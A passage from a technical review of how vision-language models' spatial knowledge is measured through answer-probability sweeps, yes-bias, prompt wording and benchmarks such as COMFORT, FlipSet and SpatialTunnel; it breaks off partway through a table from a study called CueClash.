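When Lee and colleagues define *p*, they cite *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), which compares two ways of finding out what a language model has learned about English. The direct way is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and see whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". The other is to ask the model which word is most likely to come next. To answer well, the model needs both the right probabilities and the ability to report on them, and it may lack that ability.

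Hu and Levy tested six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. There were four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview";
- judging whether a single sentence, such as "Every child have studied", is good English;
- picking the better of two sentences.

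In each task, Hu and Levy compared the direct measurement with three kinds of prompt. The direct measurement nearly always did best, with a few exceptions such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words better when given an instruction. The further a task and its prompt were from plain next-word prediction, the less the two methods agreed. Hu and Levy conclude that failing under prompting does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

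Hu and Levy connect this with an old distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. They suggest that a language model's competence could be the information in the probabilities it gives to strings of words, and its performance could be its responses to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects such a distinction for language models. He argues that people can often correct a mistake if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a model, so its errors directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that models sometimes do correct their errors, for instance when they can write out their reasoning before answering.

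Lee and colleagues define "competence" differently, as the spatial knowledge in a model's internal representations, and *p* does not measure competence under either definition. To test judgements of single sentences, Hu and Levy asked "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They counted this as a prompted judgement even though they read probabilities. "Is the ball to the right of the car?" has the same form, so by their standard the curve from a sweep measures performance, though in finer detail than the printed answers do.

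Their argument therefore applies only in part. Their warning about failures applies in full, so a flat curve does not prove that a model has no information about the ball's direction. Their comparisons of closely matched items are also relevant. To check whether the methods agreed, they subtracted the log probability of "Yes" for an ungrammatical sentence from that for its grammatical twin, which cancels any constant bias in the log probability. Subtracting the logits at neighbouring positions in a sweep likewise cancels any constant bias in the logit.

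The advantage of measuring directly does not carry over. Researchers can read a language model's next-word predictions from its output, because that output is by construction a set of probabilities for the next word. A VLM has no output defined as its estimate of where the ball is. Perhaps the closest equivalent would be to give the model the picture and compare the probabilities of two statements, "The ball is to the right of the car" and "The ball is to the left of the car". This would avoid asking a yes-or-no question, and so avoid the yes-bias, but the result would also depend on how common each phrase is in the training text.

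### Which tokens count as "Yes"?

In a model's vocabulary, "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a space in front are separate tokens, each with its own output vector. Comparing the wrong tokens can suggest a yes-bias that the model doesn't have. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. The model always began its answer with a capitalised word preceded by a space. On the hardest 3,000, half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer, it answered "Yes" 45.2% of the time. But when Jayakumar and Thilak compared the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space, "yes" had the higher logit 76.0% of the time.

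A common remedy is to take the highest logit among several spellings of each answer, as Zeng and colleagues do. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a *p* of 0.442 with the lower-case tokens and 0.539 with the best spelling, so its answer changed from "No" to "Yes" for the same picture and prompt. The remedy slightly complicates the geometry, because *d* no longer follows a single direction through the whole sweep if the spelling with the highest logit changes between pictures.

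Even with the right tokens, *p* does not show their combined probability. Probabilities of 0.0006 for "Yes" and 0.0002 for "No" give the same *p* as 0.6 and 0.2, although in the first case the model would almost certainly write something else. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, does not score a model this way if the combined probability of the possible answers never exceeds one half.

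This rule may be stricter than necessary. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,017 multiple-choice science questions with pictures by comparing the logits of the answer letters. Their published figures imply that the letters had a total probability of only about 2 × 10⁻⁸, yet the highest-scoring letter was correct 83.5% of the time. So comparing two very improbable tokens can still be informative. But without the total probability, readers cannot tell that the model was unlikely to give either answer.

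### How the wording changes the answer

The logits also depend on how the question presents the possible answers. Zeng and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B on 500 questions about objects in pictures. The accuracy of SmolVLM-256M, a very small model, fell from 71.8% to 51.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 87.0%, which could be due to chance. In an earlier run, swapping the two letters changed 401 of the small model's 500 answers but only 7 of Qwen's 487.

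Accuracy can hide such changes. When letters replaced the words on 104 yes-or-no questions about charts, SmolVLM-500M's accuracy rose by only one percentage point, but 79 of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If these questions had been positions in a sweep, the accuracy would have been almost the same, but the curve would have looked quite different.

Larger models can be sensitive to wording too, especially in spatial tasks. Frontera Del Valle asked Qwen3-VL-4B which of nine positions an object occupied in a photograph. The model was right 68.5% of the time when the options were phrases such as "top-left" and 20.0% of the time when they were pixel coordinates. Guessing would give 11.1%. The type of coordinates also changed which model did better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was level with Qwen3-VL-4B on phrases and 39 points ahead on pixel coordinates, but 54 points behind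 when the coordinates ran from 0 to 999 regardless of image size. According to the developers' reports, each model learned to use the kind of coordinates it did better with.

The curve from a sweep with a single wording depends on both the model and the wording. Repeating the sweep with a few other wordings, and with the options in both orders, would show how much the curve changes with wording and option order.

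### The first token and the written answer

The probability *p* describes the first token of the answer, which may differ from what the model goes on to write. This was a serious problem with earlier chat models. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemma's 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.2% by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers, while Mistral's model of the same size scored 53.2% and 53.6%.

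When a model answers briefly and without reasoning, the gap between the first token and the written answer can now be small. Frontera Del Valle asked for only a single number and found that the two agreed in 97% to 100% of cases where both were available. Written answers are not always a reliable standard either. In Jayakumar and Thilak's tests of InstructBLIP, the program that checked the written answers for "yes" or "no" searched the wrong place and marked every answer as "Yes", while the logits gave sensible results.

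If a model reasons first, its first token may tell us little about the answer. Li and colleagues added "Let me think step by step." to the prompt but still compared the answer letters at the very next token. On the full set of 4,241 science questions, accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 45.5%, and 94% of the answers were the first option. When they let the model write out its reasoning and then took its final choice, accuracy was 75.2%. (The effect is not universal. On another benchmark, MMBench, the added sentence raised accuracy from 93.3% to 99.1%.)

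They then trained a linear probe on the same final hidden states, which amounts to replacing the output vectors for the letters with new ones. The probe was right 78.9% of the time, so the information was still in the hidden states. But the model's answer depends on a few directions in the last layer, and its own output vectors for the letters no longer pointed in directions that would reveal that information.

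In models trained to reason, the first token is usually just the start of the reasoning. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 20 most likely first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it, for example, had nearly all its probability on one of these tokens, but its final answers were about equally accurate whichever one it started with.

For such a model, the probability of finally answering "Yes" is an average over everything it might write first:

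$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid r)$$

Here *r* is one possible piece of reasoning. Each one leads to a different final hidden state, so the average no longer corresponds to a single state's position along one direction. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) avoids this by inserting an empty reasoning phase and reading the next token's probabilities. These probabilities come from a single hidden state, but the model is tested without the reasoning it would normally do.

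### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its logits. With commercial models, researchers have only what the provider returns, usually log probabilities. If these include both answers, researchers can still calculate *d* as ln *P*(Yes) − ln *P*(No), because the softmax's sum cancels here too.

Access to token probabilities has changed repeatedly. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI restricted the log probabilities of one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. In 2025, *MORABLES* could get probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, but none from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested. *Do Stop Me Now* got the top 20 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so access may depend on which of a provider's interfaces one uses. A reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility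 and logprobs* confirms that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface does not return log probabilities for Gemini.

Access to log probabilities from OpenAI's recent models seems to depend on whether users can turn reasoning off. A user's post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series saying that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, did get them from GPT-5.1 with the reasoning effort set to "none", but not when they also required a fixed answer format. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI also lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra. If the restriction still applies, researchers cannot get *p* for Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes as the company's most capable model, and might get it for GPT-6 Sol,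 Luna and Terra only with reasoning turned off.

A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model samples its answers according to its probabilities, the share of "Yes" among the "Yes" and "No" answers approaches *p*. The number of answers needed depends on the bias. In the example with *d* = 3 + 2 cos θ, *p* is 0.993 at 0° and 0.982 at 60°. A researcher would need about 760 answers per picture to make this difference twice its standard error, or more than 27,000 for one curve. Without the constant of 3, about 54 per picture would be enough.

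Converting the counts to logit differences gives an infinite estimate of *d* if none of the answers is "No", and with 100 answers at 0° there is about an even chance of that. The provider's sampling settings can also interfere. The user who quoted the error message believes that OpenAI fixed a setting called top-p at 0.98 for some GPT-5 models. With this setting, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together reach 98% of the probability. In the example, "No" would then never appear within 60° of the best example, so that part of the curve would be flat however many answers one collected.

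Repeated sampling has one advantage over reading logits when a model reasons before it answers. The share of "Yes" among the sampled final answers estimates the probability of "Yes" averaged over all the reasoning the model could produce, which the first token's probabilities cannot provide.

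## What have sweeps shown about left, right, front and behind?

Lee and colleagues ran COMFORT on nine VLMs from 2023 and 2024. Eight are open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes each, mBLIP, GLaMM, InternLM-XComposer2 (XComposer2 below) and MiniCPM-V. The ninth is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the results describe an earlier generation.

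Unless otherwise noted, the errors in this section are cosine region parsing errors multiplied by 100. Random answers give an error of 46.3, and always answering 0.5 gives 35.4.

### Which convention and viewpoint do the answers fit?

In the scenes with two balls, the reflected convention, which most English speakers use, best fits six of the nine models. The accuracies in the last column are also based on that convention.

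| Model | Reflected | Translated | Rotated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 43.9 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 47.2% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 43.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 47.2% |
| mBLIP | 52.1 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 47.5% |
| GLaMM | 33.0 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 55.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.7 | 34.5 | 49.0 | 47.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 25.7 | 43.4 | 43.2 | 63.2% |
| XComposer2 | 20.0 | 47.3 | 50.1 | 92.4% |
| MiniCPM-V | 22.4 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 81.0% |
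| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 89.2% |

Three of these accuracies differ from the paper's summary table, which gives 47.2% for GLaMM, 63.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 55.3% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. That table seems to have the right numbers in the wrong rows. The figures above come from the detailed results and equal the averages of the four relations there. The main table on frames of reference also has these three models' errors in the wrong rows, so the figures for COMFORT-CAR below come from the detailed results too.

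The reflected and translated conventions agree on left and right, so only "in front of" and "behind" can distinguish them. Nearly all of the difference in GLaMM's error comes from "behind", where the error is 33.3 under the reflected convention and 58.3 under the translated one. For "in front of", the errors are 42.9 and 43.9, so GLaMM's preference for the reflected convention is weaker than its averages suggest.

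COMFORT-CAR adds the choice of viewpoint. When the question named no viewpoint, the same six models' answers fit the camera's frame best, with errors from 15.8 (XComposer2) to 35.1 (GPT-4o). Their errors for the car's and the woman's frames were between 43.1 and 54.3. A perfect cosine curve whose peak is 90° out of place would have an error of 50, so these errors are roughly what we would expect if the models mostly used the camera's frame.

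InstructBLIP and mBLIP showed no clear preference. Lee and colleagues attribute the two models' poor results partly to a tendency to report objects that are not there, but this does not fit all the data. With the two balls, mBLIP had an F1 score of 99.1 out of 100 on the object check but still had an error of 52.1 on the spatial questions. MiniCPM-V scored only 66.8 on the same check, about the same as InstructBLIP, but was 81.0% accurate on the spatial questions.

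The detailed errors suggest another explanation for InstructBLIP-13B. Its curve for "left" fits the woman's frame fairly well (an error of 27.8), and its curve for "right" fits the car's frame about equally well (27.6). If these results cover only objects that face left, as the published numbers suggest, the woman's left and the car's right are both the far side of the scene. The curve for "behind" also fits best with a peak on the far side, and the curve for "in front of" fits worst with a peak on the near side. So the model probably gave "Yes" a higher probability when the ball was far from the camera, whichever relation was in the question. On its own, the curve for "right" would look like moderate evidence of the car's frame.

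### Why are front and behind harder?

Most of the models did better on left and right than on front and behind. With no viewpoint named, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average error in the camera's frame was 13.9 for left and right and 29.0 for front and behind. GPT-4o's averages were 29.5 and 40.7. Its accuracy was 93.9% for "right" and 78.6% for "left", but 64.2% for "behind" and 58.1% for "in front of".

XComposer2 was more accurate on left and right than on front and behind (95.6% against 89.6%), and it also agreed better with the hemisphere reference there. It looks like an exception on cosine error, which was higher for left and right (17.7 against 14.0), probably because the model's answers changed more abruptly there, which this measure penalises.

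Depth may be one cause of the gap. From the camera's viewpoint, a model can tell left from right by the objects' horizontal positions in the picture, but to tell front from behind it has to work out which object is nearer. Mixed conventions in the training data may be another cause. If some of the text follows the translated convention, as about a quarter of the American answers in Beller and colleagues' questionnaire did, a model would get conflicting examples of "in front of" and "behind" but consistent examples of "left" and "right". With a car, people may also mean the car's own front. GPT-4o's curve for "behind" fit the car's frame slightly better than the camera's (36.7 against 38.3), which is some evidence for this last possibility.

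Lee and colleagues also interpret two irregular curves from the two-ball scenes as signs of competing conventions. GPT-4o's probability for "behind" drops sharply when the ball is exactly behind the other one, where it should be highest. LLaVA-1.5-13B's probability for "right" varies a lot between scene variants when the ball is exactly to the right. But a mixture of conventions does not explain the sharp drop very well, because mixing the reflected and translated curves for "behind" would lower and flatten the curve across the whole far side instead of creating a dip at one point.

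Lee and colleagues photographed real balls, and a ball with a laptop, at 36 positions each to see whether the results depended on computer graphics. They tested GPT-4o and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and concluded that the general trend held, though with more noise. They suspect that slight tilts of the camera and the ball caused the noise.

This is a fair summary for GPT-4o, whose errors on the photographs ranged from 17.2 to 32.4, but it is less convincing for LLaVA. With the laptop, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an error of 65.2 for "behind", and LLaVA-1.5-13B had 58.4 for "in front of". A perfect cosine curve would have to be shifted by more than 90° to produce errors that large, so slight tilts are an unlikely cause. The models may have been following a different frame or convention, but it is hard to know from only one scene.

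### Can a model with poor accuracy have a good curve?

LLaVA-1.5-7B has the second-lowest error in the table of conventions, but it is only as accurate as a responder that always answers "Yes". GPT-4o is far more accurate but has a higher error. The results for each relation help explain this.

| Relation | LLaVA-1.5-7B accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B cosine error | GPT-4o cosine error | LLaVA-1.5-7B hemisphere error | GPT-4o hemisphere error |
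|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 47.2% | 94.4% | 11.9 | 24.3 | 25.3 | 20.4 |
| Right | 47.2% | 94.4% | 13.0 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| In front of | 47.2% | 80.0% | 24.8 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 40.2 |
| Behind | 47.2% | 87.8% | 32.9 | 28.2 | 47.0 | 30.3 |

GLaMM's results on COMFORT-CAR from the camera's viewpoint are similar. Its accuracy was 47.2% on each of the four relations, so it almost certainly answered "Yes" every time. Yet its error of 23.3 was lower than GPT-4o's 28.1.

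Lee and colleagues argue that the intermediate representations of a model with a yes-bias may still respond to changes in the picture and partly match human perception. On this reading, LLaVA-1.5-7B has the spatial knowledge, but its printed answers don't show it because of the bias. They conclude that training on images and text alone gives many VLMs "reasonable spatial representations", though not robust or consistent ones. It is less clear how directly they think the new measures capture those representations, because one version of the paper says the measures evaluate the models' competence, while the conference version calls them performance metrics.

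There is good evidence that a bias is hiding something. In the scenes with a car, adding "From the camera's viewpoint" to the question should make little difference to a model that already uses the camera's frame. For GLaMM, the addition reduced accuracy from 57.8% to 47.2%, but the error barely changed (24.0 to 23.3). LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 51.6%, while its error rose only from 20.8 to 23.9. The extra words apparently made "Yes" more likely at every position without much effect on the shape of the curve. (The comparison is a little loose, because the results without a named viewpoint seem to cover only the objects that face left.)

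The cosine error may favour graded answers. A model that gave correct but all-or-nothing answers would have a cosine error of 24.0, almost the same as GPT-4o's error for "left". LLaVA-1.5-7B's lower error may therefore reflect a more gradual change in probability rather than greater accuracy about where left is. The hemisphere reference, which changes abruptly, supports this explanation for left and right, because GPT-4o has the lower error on both.

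The objection does not apply to "in front of", where LLaVA-1.5-7B has lower error than GPT-4o against both references. The same is true on COMFORT-CAR, where the hemisphere errors for this relation are 39.4 for LLaVA and 52.5 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's hemisphere errors on the other three relations in those scenes are close to LLaVA's or lower, so its higher average (35.0 against 32.5) comes from "in front of" alone. For that relation, LLaVA's probabilities seem to follow the camera's frame more closely than GPT-4o's, even though LLaVA's answers are less accurate.

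The two readings are compatible because they are about different things. LLaVA-1.5-7B's low errors for left and right are strong evidence that its answer probabilities depend on the ball's position, even though it always answers "Yes", but they aren't evidence that it represents left and right better than GPT-4o does. The low errors also don't help a user who gets "Yes" to every question, unless they can read the probabilities and set a different threshold.

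A measure based only on how the probabilities rank would make the comparison fairer. It could be the percentage of pairs, each with one ball position inside the acceptable region and one outside, in which the inside picture has the higher probability. A constant bias would not affect the result, and a perfect cosine curve and a perfect all-or-nothing response would both score 100%. Lee and colleagues do not report this measure, and the published averages are not enough to calculate it.

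Lee and colleagues do not always treat a good curve as evidence of knowledge. They describe GLaMM's spatial understanding as poor, even though its error on COMFORT-CAR is lower than GPT-4o's. They take this poor understanding as a sign that learning to locate individual objects does not automatically help with the relations between them. But if LLaVA has spatial knowledge despite its low accuracy, GLaMM could too.

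### Is GPT-4o really as inconsistent as random answers?

One of Lee and colleagues' main criticisms of GPT-4o is that its opposite consistency is not significantly better than that of random answers (44.2). The value that fits this remark is 43.1, which the table of results seems to give under the wrong heading. (The version published at ICLR in 2025 has the same numbers under the same headings, so it does not settle the matter.)

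Even if 43.1 is the right value, the criticism may be too harsh. Lee and colleagues scored every set of answers twice, once against the correct direction and once against the opposite one. A ball exactly 90° from the best example counts as outside the region both times, so a "No" there raises both accuracies. For both "left" and "right", GPT-4o's two accuracies were 94.4% and 11.1%. They add up to 105.6%, which is possible only if the model answered "No" at every 90° position.

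GPT-4o also averaged two mistakes per sweep on each of these relations. Since it rejected the ball at 90°, it probably also rejected it at wider angles, so the mistakes were most likely rejections inside the half-circle. A hypothetical responder that answers "Yes" from −70° to 70° and "No" everywhere else would make two such mistakes. The table compares this responder with GPT-4o.

| Measure | Invented responder | GPT-4o, left | GPT-4o, right |
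|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Cosine error | 25.9 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| Hemisphere error | 23.6 | 20.4 | 19.0 |

This responder would reject both "left" and "right" at six of the 36 positions, three around the exact front and three around the exact back. Its opposite consistency would be √(6/36), or 40.8, which is nearly as bad as random answers. Yet its answers are sensible, and the students in Franklin and colleagues' experiment left even wider gaps between "left" and "right". So GPT-4o's poor score could come largely from using "left" and "right" strictly rather than from giving contradictory answers.

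### Does GPT-4o follow the conventions of other languages?

Because languages differ in their conventions, Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages. They started with 132 that Google's translation service supports and dropped 23 because either the model did not answer "yes" or "no" as instructed or the question changed when they translated it back into English. The questions did not specify a viewpoint.

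With only four ball positions per language, the size of an error is not very informative, and differences in error between conventions are more useful. The cosine reference is 0.5 at two of the four positions, so a responder that gives only 0 or 1 has an error of at least 35.4, however accurate it is. A responder that always gives 0.5 also has an error of 35.4, but it has that error under every convention.

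| Language | Reflected | Rotated | Translated | Car's own frame | Convention Lee and colleagues give for speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 | 50.9 | Reflected |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 52.0 | Rotated |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 54.0 | Translated |

GPT-4o's answers fit the reflected convention best in all three languages, by wide margins. The result was similar in nearly all the other languages, but in Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic the answers were close to random. Lee and colleagues worry that English conventions may be overriding those of other languages, and suggest that the cause could be developers' heavy use of machine-translated captions in training. They compare this to a 2014 study by Bohnemeyer and colleagues, in which speakers of indigenous languages used the reflected convention more often in their own language if they knew Spanish better.

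The results for Tamil and Hausa fit this explanation, but the test has several weaknesses. The prompts were machine-translated, and no Tamil or Hausa speakers checked them. The conventions listed for speakers come from earlier research, so nobody knows how these speakers would describe the pictures in the test. The setup also followed COMFORT-CAR, where the objects have fronts of their own, while the three conventions mainly concern objects without fronts. Finally, a reflected answer is not necessarily wrong in Hausa. Lee and colleagues say the language permits the English-like interpretation, although speakers favour it less and may find it confusing.

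### What happens when the question names another viewpoint?

Lee and colleagues also told the models which viewpoint to use. For the car's or the woman's viewpoint, every model's accuracy was between 47.2% and 53.4%. XComposer2 was 85.6% accurate from the camera's viewpoint, but only 51.0% from the car's and 53.2% from the woman's. They describe this as close to chance and conclude that VLMs struggle to adopt other frames of reference. They suspect this is because people usually caption online images from the viewer's position.

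A model could score near 50% by always using the camera's frame, whatever viewpoint the question names. Its region for each relation would be 90° away from the correct one. The two half-circles share 8 of the 36 positions, and another 10 are outside both, so its answers would be correct at 18 positions, or 50%. A confused model answering at random would have about the same accuracy. Telling the two apart would require comparing the curves from these questions with the camera's frame, but the published results compare them only with the frame the question named.

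Some models partly responded to the instruction. When the question named the woman's viewpoint, LLaVA-1.5-7B's error in her frame fell from 40.2 to 27.5 for "in front of" but rose from 49.1 to 55.0 for "behind". A model that had adopted her viewpoint should have improved on both. Perhaps mentioning the woman made "Yes" more likely on one side of the car for both relations, which would move one curve closer to her frame and the other further from it.

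In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated egocentric answers from other mistakes. Each picture in their benchmark, FlipSet, shows a card printed with a few characters and a toy monkey on the other side of it. The question is what the monkey sees. If the card reads "81", the options are "18" (the correct answer), "81" (the camera's view), "78" (a string that looks similar) and "87" (an unrelated one). There are 28 strings, each with 12 arrangements of the options, making 336 questions.

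The 103 models were right 9.0% of the time on average, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 33.9%. In 75.9% of all answers, the models gave the camera's view. (The abstract calls this a share of errors, but that share would be about 83%.) This is more direct evidence of an egocentric bias than COMFORT's near-chance accuracies, because a model that was guessing would spread its answers over the options.

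Wang and colleagues then gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models recognised that the monkey had a different view 90.4% of the time, but were right only 26.1% of the time when asked to rotate the characters with no monkey involved. These models scored 10.3% on the original task. Wang and colleagues argue that the models have both component skills but cannot combine them, because 22 of the 24 scored lower on the original task than the product of their scores on the two simpler ones.

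That argument is fairly weak for most of the models. An average of 26.1% on a four-option task is hardly evidence that they can rotate anything, so there may have been little to combine. The argument is stronger for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which recognised the different view every time and rotated the characters correctly 50.5% of the time.

FlipSet's answer key is also questionable. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright, with the monkey facing the back of the card. From there the monkey would see a blank surface or, if the print showed through, a mirror image. The key instead gives the characters turned upside down, as they would look to someone across a table from a card lying flat. For "81" the two views are nearly the same, but a "q" becomes a "b" when turned upside down and a "p" in a mirror. One model answered "p", explaining that the monkey was looking from the opposite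 side, and this counted as an error. The camera's view is wrong in either case, so the problem affects the accuracies more than the evidence of egocentric bias. Still, a model might choose the string visible in the image if no option matched the view it had worked out.

*SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) also reports a strong egocentric bias, in a test of 43 open and proprietary models. Its tasks progress from moving or rotating a single object to working out how a scene with several objects looks from another position. The models had particular trouble with rotation and answered inconsistently when a question was reworded or replaced with a symmetrical version. People were right 91.2% of the time. Their response times correlated strongly with the models' accuracy across tasks, so people and models may find some of the same tasks difficult. Larger models did better, with some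 abilities improving smoothly and others appearing only at larger sizes. This is another reason not to assume that COMFORT's results, mostly from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, apply to larger models.

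## Does the curve follow the spatial relation or something else that changes with it?

When a ball rolls around to the far side of a car, its direction from the car changes, but it also moves up the picture, looks smaller, falls on different image patches and may be partly hidden by the car. If a model's probability of "Yes" to "Is the ball behind the car?" rises smoothly along the way, any of these changes could be causing the rise.

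### What else changes when the ball moves

Simple geometry ties two of these changes together. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, work it out for a camera that looks straight ahead from a height *H* above flat ground. If the focal length is *f*, a point on the ground at distance *Z* appears below the horizon by

$$v = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

Objects farther along the ground appear higher in the picture. They also look smaller, because apparent size is proportional to 1/*Z*, where *Z* is the distance from the camera. A ball rolling away from the camera therefore moves up in the picture as it shrinks.

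Suppose a car is 10 metres from such a camera and a ball circles it at 2 metres. A responder that looks only at the ball's height in the picture, and gives "behind" a probability that rises in a straight line with it, would have this normalised curve:

$$\widehat{p}(\theta) = 3 - \frac{12}{5 + \cos\theta}$$

The curve is 1 at 0°, 0.6 at 90° and 0 at 180°. Its region parsing error against the cosine reference is 0.06, while the lowest average error of any model in COMFORT's two-ball scenes was 0.20. A responder that uses only the ball's apparent size would produce the same curve, so a model could score almost perfectly on "behind" without representing distance.

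The problem is most serious for relations that involve depth, such as "in front of", "behind" and "closer", and less serious for left and right from the camera's viewpoint.

### Height in the picture and distance

In photographs, farther objects usually appear higher in the picture. Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, a multiple-choice test on indoor scenes, by the relative height of the two objects. The farther object was higher in 80.9% of the questions, lower in 10.7%, and nearly level with the nearer one in the rest. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, answered 73.3% correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower.

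Since photographs also differ in other ways, Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-generated scenes inside a square tunnel. Each scene has two objects at fixed distances from the camera. Each object can be in any of 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling, which gives 256 arrangements. Each arrangement has 12 versions that differ in colour, shape, size and lighting, for a total of 3,072 images. The same object is always farther away, so this sweep changes the layout of the picture while keeping the relation constant.

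They asked four questions about each image, such as "Is the red cube closer to the camera than the blue sphere?", varying which object came first and whether the word was "closer" or "farther". The score for a question is *p*, the relative probability of Yes, if "Yes" is correct, and 1 − *p* if "No" is correct. "Yes" is correct for two of the four questions and "No" for the other two, so a model that ignores the image and always gives the same *p* averages exactly 0.5, however strongly it favors "Yes".

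| Model | Score when the farther object is higher | Score when it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.776 | 0.360 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.565 | 0.487 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.504 | 0.471 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B after 2 million spatial examples | 0.875 | 0.749 |
| RoboRefer-2B, trained for robotics | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.948 | 0.880 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score fell well below 0.5 when height and distance pointed to different answers, so its answers depended more on height than on distance. The original NVILA had the smallest gap between its scores with and without this conflict, but only because it could hardly judge distance. A small gap is therefore a good sign only when both scores are high.

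Min and colleagues write that the bias grows as models train on more spatial data, but in the tunnel it grew only at first. NVILA's gap rose from 0.033 to 0.267 after 400,000 examples, then fell to 0.127 after 2 million. Molmo's gap showed a similar rise and fall.

Turning on reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 67.3% to 98.0% when the farther object was higher and from 55.2% to 92.2% when it was lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more accurate when the farther object was lower (93.3%) than when it was higher (90.5%).

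In the tunnel, however, an object on the inner surface appears nearer the centre of the picture the farther away it is. A model could therefore answer most questions correctly by treating the more central object as the farther one. High scores in the tunnel rule out reliance on height, but not on other features of the picture, such as distance from the centre.

A second sweep kept the objects' distances constant and varied their sizes, so that the farther object went from a third of the nearer one's size to three times its size. NVILA's score after 2 million examples fell from 0.895 to 0.689, and Molmo's from 0.888 to 0.643. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's curve was flat at about 0.5, which shows an inability to judge distance in these scenes rather than resistance to the size cue.

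Min and colleagues also looked for the mixture of height and distance in the hidden states. They took the last token's hidden state for a question about two objects, swapped the objects in the question and subtracted one state from the other. Averaging these differences gave a vector μ for each of "above", "below", "far" and "close". They then measured how well the vectors line up, using the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two pairs fit the bias ("above" with "far" and "below" with "close"), and two go against it ("above" with "close" and "below" with "far"). If the average cosine is *S*<sub>fit</sub> for the first two pairs and *S*<sub>against</sub> for the other two, the index is

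$$\text{VD-EI} = \frac{S_{\text{fit}} - S_{\text{against}}}{2}$$

The index is 0 if the model represents height and distance independently and positive if it associates "above" with "far". The published values run from 0.279 to 0.606. But the images came from EmbSpatial-Bench, where the farther object is usually higher. If the hidden state encoded the objects' heights and distances, the "far" vector would have an "above" component even in a model that represented the two separately. A positive index is therefore weaker evidence that a model confuses height with distance than the scores from the tunnel are.

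Another of their measures, the average similarity between the individual difference vectors for distance, is less open to this objection. It shows how consistently a model encodes distance along one direction. When they calculated it from tunnel images, it correlated strongly across models with accuracy on photographs where the farther object was lower (0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for CV-Bench, another set of questions about photographs). *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) studies the same bias by editing the model, and links depth answers that follow height to the vision encoder's codes for vertical position.

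### When the picture misleads frontier models

Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, extends the conflict between picture and scene to five relations and to newer models. The scenes contain four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a flat floor, and the model judges whether a statement about them is true. For each relation, Dan chose a simple cue that someone could read off the picture:

| Relation | Cue in the picture |
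|---|---|
| One object is closer to the camera | It covers more pixels |
| One object is taller | It is taller in pixels |
| Two objects touch | Their outlines meet or nearly meet |
| One object is between two others | It looks between them in the picture |
| An object fits through a gap | The gap is at least as wide in pixels as the object |

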